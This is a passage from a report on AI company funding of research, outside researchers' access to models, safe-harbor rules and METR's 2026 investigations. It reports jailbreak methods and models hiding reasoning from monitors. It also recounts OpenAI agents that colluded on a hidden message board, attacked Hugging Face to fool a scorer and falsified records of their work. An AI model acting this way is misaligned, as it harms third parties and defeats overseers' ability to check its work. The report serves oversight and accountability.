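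*What Limits Us?* (2026) provides some evidence about candour by comparing the weaknesses that language-processing researchers admitted in their own papers. Papers from large companies acknowledged a limited scope 57% of the time, compared with 64% for other papers. Company papers were slightly more likely to admit that a method had performed poorly, but that difference could be due to chance. If companies put more spin on their AI papers than universities do, this measure detects only a little of it.

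### Influence or selection?

None of these studies shows that company money changes what AI researchers conclude. Companies may fund researchers who already agree with them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company ties change researchers' priorities or companies support researchers whose priorities already suit them.

Funders can still distort a field by choosing which researchers to support. For example, ten researchers might study how chatbots' design makes people dependent on them, while another ten study why some users are prone to dependence, with each publishing one paper a year. If a company funds the second ten, and they can then afford assistants and publish three papers a year each, the share of papers about users rises from 50% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind or reported anything false. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* similarly argues that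 OpenAI's support for philosophers makes their sincere views more visible than those of their unfunded colleagues.

A difference in topics does not make either group's findings false. Companies may concentrate on alignment because they can train large models, and leave research on AI in hospitals to universities that have medical schools. This division of labour would be sensible if universities covered the topics that companies leave out. But only 6% of the university papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample dealt with the risks they searched for, so more independent funding would not fill the gap unless funders asked for that work.

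Comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, as Bosten and Kleinberg suggest, would provide better evidence because it would hold their personality and training roughly constant. A funder could go further by choosing among equally good applicants by lottery and comparing what the winners and losers publish. For safety research, the most useful comparison would be between company-funded and independent researchers' conclusions about the same model, which would test whether company money produces more reassuring answers.

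### The case for research inside companies

Company researchers can do work that outsiders cannot. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that much of the progress relied on private data and computing power that universities could not get on similar terms. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that papers written jointly by industry and academic researchers are more likely than others to produce new and important knowledge.

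Some industry-funded research has reflected poorly on the companies that funded it. Anthropic has published studies of how language models flatter their users and exploit flaws in their training. In 2025 it also reported that people had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, to develop malware and to run networks of fake political accounts. An outsider could hardly have discovered this, because only Anthropic could see the conversations. Cutting companies out of safety research would mean losing such findings.

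However, companies choose which bad news to release. Strauss and colleagues argue that AI companies' disclosures focus on malicious users and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. A report about catching criminals may improve a company's reputation, unlike a report that its most profitable feature is addictive. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns editors to be careful when company scientists have had a "first look" at results, because those scientists could quietly drop a project whose findings they disliked.

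Published papers can't be used to measure how often AI companies withhold safety results, and many of these companies publish hardly anything. More than half of the AI start-ups worth over $1 billion have never played a leading role in a scientific paper, according to a report by Celina Zhao quoted in Roughly Daily. Companies could address the suspicion that they withhold results by registering important safety tests with an outside body before running them. Anyone could then count how many results were never published, even if the details of some had to stay secret.

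### Philanthropic funders have views too

Foundations do not lose sales when research makes AI look dangerous, so they lack the most obvious motive for hiding bad news. But they select people who share their priorities. Three philanthropic funders, including the Omidyar Network and the Sloan Foundation, helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues, who blame the neglect of everyday harms partly on an "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. They think this ideology spread from companies into universities. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, by contrast, went to research on alignment, one of the areas that Strauss and colleagues think already receives too much of companies' attention.

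Both views of what matters may be reasonable, and a field with several kinds of funder is likely to cover more ground than one with a single kind. Philanthropy may also be biased in the opposite direction from industry. A foundation that funds research because it fears a particular risk has less reason to keep funding someone who finds that the risk is small. Its grantees could therefore be slow to publish reassuring results, just as company researchers could be slow to publish alarming ones.

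## What company rules allow outside researchers to study

Suppose a foundation gives a university team $1 million to find out whether a new AI model could help a novice break into a hospital's computers. The team can hire good people and pay for as much use of the model as it wants. But it needs the developer's permission to test the model without its safety filters or to find out what went into its training, so the developer can limit what the grant achieves.

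### What each kind of access can answer

The team can ask the model for help through the public interface, as any customer would. Researchers have learned a lot this way. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many weaknesses that outsiders found in released models. For example, people could get forbidden requests past GPT-4's safeguards by translating them into languages with little written material online. Customers could also undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further on extra examples) through the company's own service. Public access is well suited to studying how the product behaves and whether ordinary users can defeat its safeguards.

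Testing a model through an ordinary customer account is a poor way to find out what it can do. If the model does not help a research team plan an attack on a hospital, the team cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill, has learned to refuse, or never received the question because a filter blocked it. Limits on how many requests a customer can send may also prevent the team from running enough tests, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

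Testing a model without safety filters helps evaluators tell whether it failed because it lacks a skill or because its safeguards blocked the answer. The developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switches off the separate programs that screen questions and answers. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the skill. Some developers also let evaluators read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can reveal whether it is holding back. This reasoning may be getting less reliable, though. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that company insiders told Axios the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them.

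Researchers can measure a model's behaviour more precisely when they have access to its internal data. Suppose a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question one time in 1,000. A team that sees only the answers has a 63% chance of observing this at least once in 1,000 attempts. A team that can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can read the one-in-1,000 probability after a single attempt. With permission to fine-tune the model on hacking examples, the team could also bring out skills that the model does not normally show. With full access, it could search the network's internal activity for signs of deception. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered dangerous behaviour that questions and answers had missed.

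Training records help explain why a model behaves as it does. A model might do well on a safety test because it is safe, or because it learned in training to pass tests of that kind. Cotra notes that outsiders find it hard to tell which explains the results companies report. They would have a much better chance if they could search the training data for similar tests and try versions of the model saved at different stages of training.

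Staff interviews and internal documents can show what happened inside the company, such as whether anyone warned that the model was good at attacking hospitals and whether a manager overruled them. Testing the model would not reveal this. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's own Risk Report, so they could criticise its reasoning but had little chance of discovering what it left out.

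What outside evaluators can study also depends on how much time they get. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that fail. During longer testing, however, the developer may change the model and release a version the evaluators never saw.

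Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. The first provides questions and answers and a little background information, which might be enough for a minor update. The third provides full access to the model's internals and detailed records, which would suit a large jump in capability. These access levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels for audits.

### The rules in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. All seven had published rules on acceptable use, but few protected researchers who broke those rules to test a model.

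| Policy | Companies that had it |
| --- | --- |
| Access to more than the model's answers | Meta (downloadable weights), OpenAI (a few of the probabilities behind each word) |
| Legal protection for security research | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI |
| Legal protection for research on model safety | OpenAI, with unclear limits |
| Details of how the company enforced its rules | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Some explanation when it blocked a user | Google, Inflection |
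| A way to appeal | Inflection, Midjourney, OpenAI |

In the companies' rules, security research meant work on traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. It did not include getting a chatbot to write hate speech or ignore its safety rules, which the companies' terms generally prohibited whatever the reason. Cohere, however, allowed deliberate attacks on its system if researchers reported harmful results immediately. Anthropic and Meta offered some legal protection but kept "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith, so researchers could not know in advance whether they would be protected.

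OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It repeatedly suspended the account of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation after Southen helped show that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which could make it difficult to replace an account, and the lost subscriptions soon came to hundreds of dollars. In its terms, the company warned customers that if their copyright violations cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

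The paper provides good evidence of what the written rules were, but weaker evidence of how much research they prevented. Its account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved, and they say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The evidence could be biased in either direction, because people who worry about suspension are more likely to join such a project, but those who gave up on this kind of research altogether would not appear in it.

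Some researchers may also have changed what they studied. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers had an incentive to test milder attacks, or to work with text instead of more shocking images, because the companies' reactions were hard to predict. Researchers could apply to research access programmes instead of breaking the rules, but applicants without contacts at the company sometimes heard nothing back.

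More than 350 people signed an open letter in March 2024 calling on AI companies to protect independent research. OpenAI had already extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, which suggests at least part of the problem was easy to fix.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It is unclear whether this covers someone who tricks a chatbot. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that it does not apply to people who misuse information they are entitled to access. But the court did not decide whether a company's written terms can determine what is off limits, which is the question that matters most to safety researchers.

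Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to bring criminal charges under this law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and research into a chatbot's bias or bad advice may not count as security research. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI has already accused the New York Times in court of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for the newspaper's copyright lawsuit.

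Researchers who bypass a model's safeguards could also violate Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss requested one for researchers who study bias in generative AI.

The Copyright Office advised against the exemption, and the Librarian turned it down in October 2024. The office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. This seems right, since permission to bypass a digital lock would not reopen an artist's account that Midjourney had closed. The decision made the companies' own rules more important, because those rules were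 the main obstacle.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) urged the US government to intervene. They pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect people who look for security flaws, but does not do the same for people who look for safety flaws.

### Legal and technical safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments, one of which is a legal safe harbor. Under it, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for testing and reporting. It would treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim against them for bypassing its safeguards, and publicly confirm their good faith if somebody else sued. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, whereas Anthropic and Meta were the only judges under their own policies.

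The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testing and would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research for conflicting with the company's interests.

In return, researchers would have several duties:

- They test only the systems that the company has opened to testing.
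- They report weaknesses promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- They do not disrupt systems, destroy data or harm other users.
- If they come across someone else's private data, they stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

To use the technical safe harbor, the hospital team would first register its members, their university, the account they will use and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When the team's questions set off an alarm, the company would find the registration and check that the questions match the plan and that the team has not broken the reporting rules. If the company suspended the account anyway, the team could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within about 30 days.

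Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities or nonprofits decide who gets access. The University of Michigan has done this for Meta's social media data. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them.

These plans would work well for professors but less well for others, because one of the checks is whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution. An independent artist like Southen might have no university to vouch for him, although his findings were among the paper's best examples. A legal safe harbor also cannot protect anyone from prosecution. Some sexual images are illegal to create even for a safety test, so governments would have to protect that work.

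In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people for reporting security flaws, published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to make limited exceptions to its terms of service and not to sue or report people for good-faith testing, even if they bypass its safeguards. The statement covers any "unintended outcome" of an AI system, so it goes well beyond traditional security. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy.

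It is weaker than the 2024 proposal in other ways. It has no appeals process and does not specify who judges good faith. It applies to research reported to the company while the programme is active, so a team that published its findings without telling the company might lose the protection. It also has no effect on developers that do not adopt it.

Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. In March 2025 Longpre and many of the same colleagues published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, programmes at each developer to receive the reports, and a shared system for passing them on to everyone affected. A trick that works on one company's model often works on others. Without a shared system, a hospital team that found such a trick would have to contact each company separately and follow each one's rules on publication.

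### Companies' concerns

Companies have reason to be cautious, because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, and the hospital team's questions would look much like a real attacker's. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects people who follow the rules, whoever they are, so anyone who used the model to attack a real hospital would lose the protection. This answers the concern about lawsuits, since a court can examine the facts afterwards. It is a less convincing reason to leave accounts open, because a company may discover too late that a user is a criminal. Registration and vouching by universities would reduce this risk, though Longpre and colleagues admit that the trade-off needs more study.

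Deeper access also exposes trade secrets. Evaluators who see the probabilities behind a model's answers can sometimes work out its size and part of its design. Someone who tests several companies' models may unintentionally pass know-how from one company to another. A helpful-only model would also be dangerous if it reached someone who wanted to misuse it.

Outside researchers' security is another weak point. According to METR (2026), attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that held several developers' secrets would be a more tempting target.

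Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. Evaluators can study a model's internals through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can read sensitive documents in a supervised room, use accounts that expire automatically, and work on systems that record every file they open. Banks and other industries already use such methods. The paper's case rests mostly on these comparisons, since few AI companies have given outsiders enough access to test the methods. The precautions also take up staff time, which companies could save by appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms instead of negotiating each contract from scratch.

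One risk on their list differs from the rest, which is that a company's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. That would harm the company, but revealing such behaviour is one of the main reasons for having independent research, so a company should not be able to refuse access on those grounds.

User privacy is a harder problem. To learn how often people ask a chatbot for medical advice and act on bad answers, researchers would need data on real conversations. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, could help. Researchers would send in a program that counts the relevant conversations and returns only the totals, so they would never read anyone's messages. Charnock and colleagues discuss enclaves mainly as a way to study models and training data, and caution that these tools are still too slow and cumbersome for routine large-scale use.

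### Who gets access now

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. But its chart of company practices comes from the 2024 review, so it provides little information about later changes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists the deep access that companies gave safety researchers as of July 2025.

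| Company | Deep access for outside researchers |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Meta, Zhipu AI | Downloadable weights of their frontier models |
| Google DeepMind | Downloadable weights of Gemma 3, which is not a frontier model |
| xAI | Downloadable weights of Grok-1, which is not a frontier model |
| OpenAI | A public service for fine-tuning its models |
| Anthropic | Employee-level access for one researcher from Redwood Research |

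Models with downloadable weights give outsiders the most freedom. The hospital team could run one on its own computers, remove its safeguards and examine its internals, without needing an account that the company could suspend. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. But the team would not have the training records, and its results might not apply to more capable models whose weights other companies do not release.

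Since then, access by invitation has changed the most. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk team, according to a report on a Ukrainian news site (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). It encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove a few set categories of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

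Even when researchers have such access, readers may learn little about the evidence. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, a wider power than the one it had described three weeks earlier. It said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, and Anthropic may be right, but other researchers now have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

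OpenAI announced in September 2026 that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before release. At the time, it had named no partners and set no terms, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November.

Evaluators have tried to influence the terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published a letter in September 2026 with supporters including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum asked for the same access as a company's internal assessors, contact with the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. It also asked each company to admit evaluators with different specialities and views.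 Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

None of this helps the university team, which still has to work as a customer. Companies also choose whom to invite, so they could favour evaluators whose views they like, even if they never interfere with the results.

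### Models that outsiders never see

The 2024 proposals applied to models that the public could already use. This made sense when developers released their best models fairly soon after building them. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt whether the companies can release them safely. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

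A safe harbor does not help researchers who have no access to the model. If a company plans to release a model in six months, outsiders can test it then, but the company may never release a model it uses only internally. It might sell products made with that model's help, such as software or new drugs, and outsiders could examine those products without learning much about the model.

Unreleased models caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The important questions about such models are how they behave on the company's own computers and whether its staff can control them. To answer them, researchers need the model, internal records and staff interviews, which they can get only if the company invites them or the law requires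 it.

Governments can also limit who sees a model. In June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers approved by the Trump administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two new models offline after the administration barred foreign nationals from using them. The government later let Anthropic offer one of them to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI expected its restriction to last only weeks, but during that time independent researchers had no ordinary way to buy access, and those from other countries had even less chance of getting it.

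Even Britain's AI Security Institute, with far more money and influence than any university team, needs companies' permission to test their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its pre-release access to models after a hold by the White House, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The institute's budget had not fallen in the meantime, so the interruption had nothing to do with money.

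## Investigations of AI companies by outsiders in 2026

Companies decide what outsiders may examine, so the best evidence of what deeper access can achieve comes from the few times a company has granted it. METR carried out several investigations with such access in 2026. In two of the most important, it examined an attack by OpenAI's agents and how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, November |
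| --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked for it | OpenAI invited METR after the attack became public | Anthropic offered METR the access |
| Who paid | METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free credits | METR took no fee, but used free tokens |
| Length | Six days on site | Eleven weeks |
| Team | Three people | Equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff |
| Access | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, their messages, and nine researchers | Data on training, staffing and test scores, about 15 interviews, and a private risk report |
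| What the company could remove | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | Any non-public information |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

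About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had used a forbidden method, so they started looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents reached their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

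Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first gave them two days and about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they wrote in their drafts that there were gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 records.

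The team checked OpenAI's claim that this larger set was nearly complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking in its records for the agents that had written them. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its records had written well over 95% of the messages. The check worked because OpenAI had supplied two separate datasets, so evidence of an agent missing from one would have appeared in the other.

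In July, OpenAI said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because securing the solutions would do little to stop agents that already have them.

The team also found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own work. About 7% succeeded, though only in small and obvious tests. Their written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, and METR found none about falsifying records to fool people. That is mildly reassuring about these agents' aims, but a falsified record would mislead a human investigator whatever the agent's aim.

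Nobody could have read all the records, many of which ran to millions of tokens. At an ordinary reading speed, one record of two million tokens would take a person about 100 hours, and 1,300 of that length would take about 65 years of full-time work. The team therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers.

The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy reviewing the case suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change. METR noticed no outright lies in the model's work but was not confident that it would have caught them. A model from another developer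 might have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read its records.

Lack of money did not hold the team back. The free credits alone were worth as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate a whole AAL-1 audit costs, but METR could have afforded them. It reports on its *Updates* page that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. OpenAI also let the team use the model at up to ten times the original speed limit and switched off filters that had blocked the analysis of hacking material. An ordinary customer probably could not have bought either.

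### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR found that it had, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

The investigation did not cover three of METR's other questions: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. It therefore explains one week of the agents' conduct fairly well but provides little evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

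The choice of questions had much the same effect here as in sponsored food research. The question OpenAI added draws attention to a badly designed test, while the excluded question about training would have drawn it to OpenAI. Even if every published answer were correct, readers would still get a picture that favours the company.

OpenAI had the power to redact the report and used it fairly lightly. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR said that, apart from the redactions it had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

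More worryingly, METR writes in a footnote to the report that it knew criticism might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the admission, but the footnote is direct evidence that dependence on access can influence an evaluator who takes no fee. Italy's hand-picked auditors had a similar reason to please the mayors who could reappoint them.

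### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR's investigation at Anthropic was not about a single incident. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so models could become more capable faster than people learn to control them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

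METR's team worked from August 12 to October 29. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
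| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

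METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the true speed is 1.9 times the old speed, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

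### A risk report that was less than clear

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

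METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published wording was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but readers could not have known how close Anthropic was to its own threshold without seeing the private version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

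An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey had a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. In November, METR could also tell readers how the public wording differed from the company's private estimate.

Cotra, who did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's work may have hastened the change, though Anthropic was already moving toward that conclusion.

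### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The public evidence cannot settle whether Anthropic had observed a doubling. The confidence interval for the main estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values below and above two, and the figure with other developers included is well below two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR found no obvious bottlenecks, but readers have to trust it on this. Full publication might not have settled the question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible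 interpretations.

Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and the same details would have been commercially valuable. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the decision was due to safety and how much to self-interest.

Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A less drastic option would be to let a second group of evaluators see the unredacted evidence and publish whether they agree with METR. This would work like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

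### Investigations after incidents

On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating cases in which AI agents defy their developers' or users' intentions. It had already documented 44 such incidents across the industry. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

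Investigators would need to do the following:

- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete records of what the agents did;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind.

METR would also like developers to retrain models without certain parts of the training data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that shorter ones could establish the basic facts first.

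At OpenAI, the team got interviews and most of the records. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted and withdrawn even from its own researchers. This precaution was defensible because the model had just attacked another company, but it prevented the most useful experiment, putting the model in a similar situation to see whether it attacked again.

### Assessors who stay inside the company

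*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, proposes replacing occasional visits by evaluators with continuous assessment. Evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices and see whatever its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. The company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. Evaluators would examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models are aligned. The paper notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

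The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company would publish a response, for which a senior employee would be accountable. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body and, as the system matures, to a government.

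The narrower right to redact might have changed little at Anthropic, because details of how a company does its research count as sensitive under almost any definition. Continuous access would have made more difference at OpenAI, because evaluators who were already there could have started work without first negotiating terms and followed the agents' activity past July 13. They might not have noticed the attack any sooner, since OpenAI's own staff missed it for a week. In October, researchers from METR and Redwood also reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents.

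Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also become reluctant to criticise them. Fixed terms, like those of Italy's auditors, would reduce this risk, but few people could replace the evaluators whose terms end.

### Who gets invited

In both cases outsiders reported something important that the company had not told the public. But two investigations are too few to show how often companies' own accounts need correcting, and they are not a random sample. OpenAI invited METR after the attack became public, when the company had less to lose from scrutiny. A developer with a serious incident that nobody else knows about has much less reason to invite outside investigators.

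METR also led both investigations, and it has an unusually long record of working with developers. It lists earlier pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A group the companies knew less well, or one known for harsher criticism, might not have received the same access.

Air accident investigators avoid this problem because the law specifies which crashes they must examine. In a voluntary version for AI, an independent body could start by drawing ten of METR's 44 documented incidents at random and asking each developer for the same records and interviews. If the body published any refusals, those would be informative too.

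## Independent research paid for with AI company money

METR took no fee from OpenAI or Anthropic for its 2026 investigations, but many other independent researchers accept AI company money, often through a fund with several donors. Three of these funds have quite different rules.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Multi-agent safety call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | October 2023 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
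| Size | Over $10 million | Over £27 million | Up to $10 million |
| Company donors | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Google.org |
| Other donors | McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn | British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences and other private donors | Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA |
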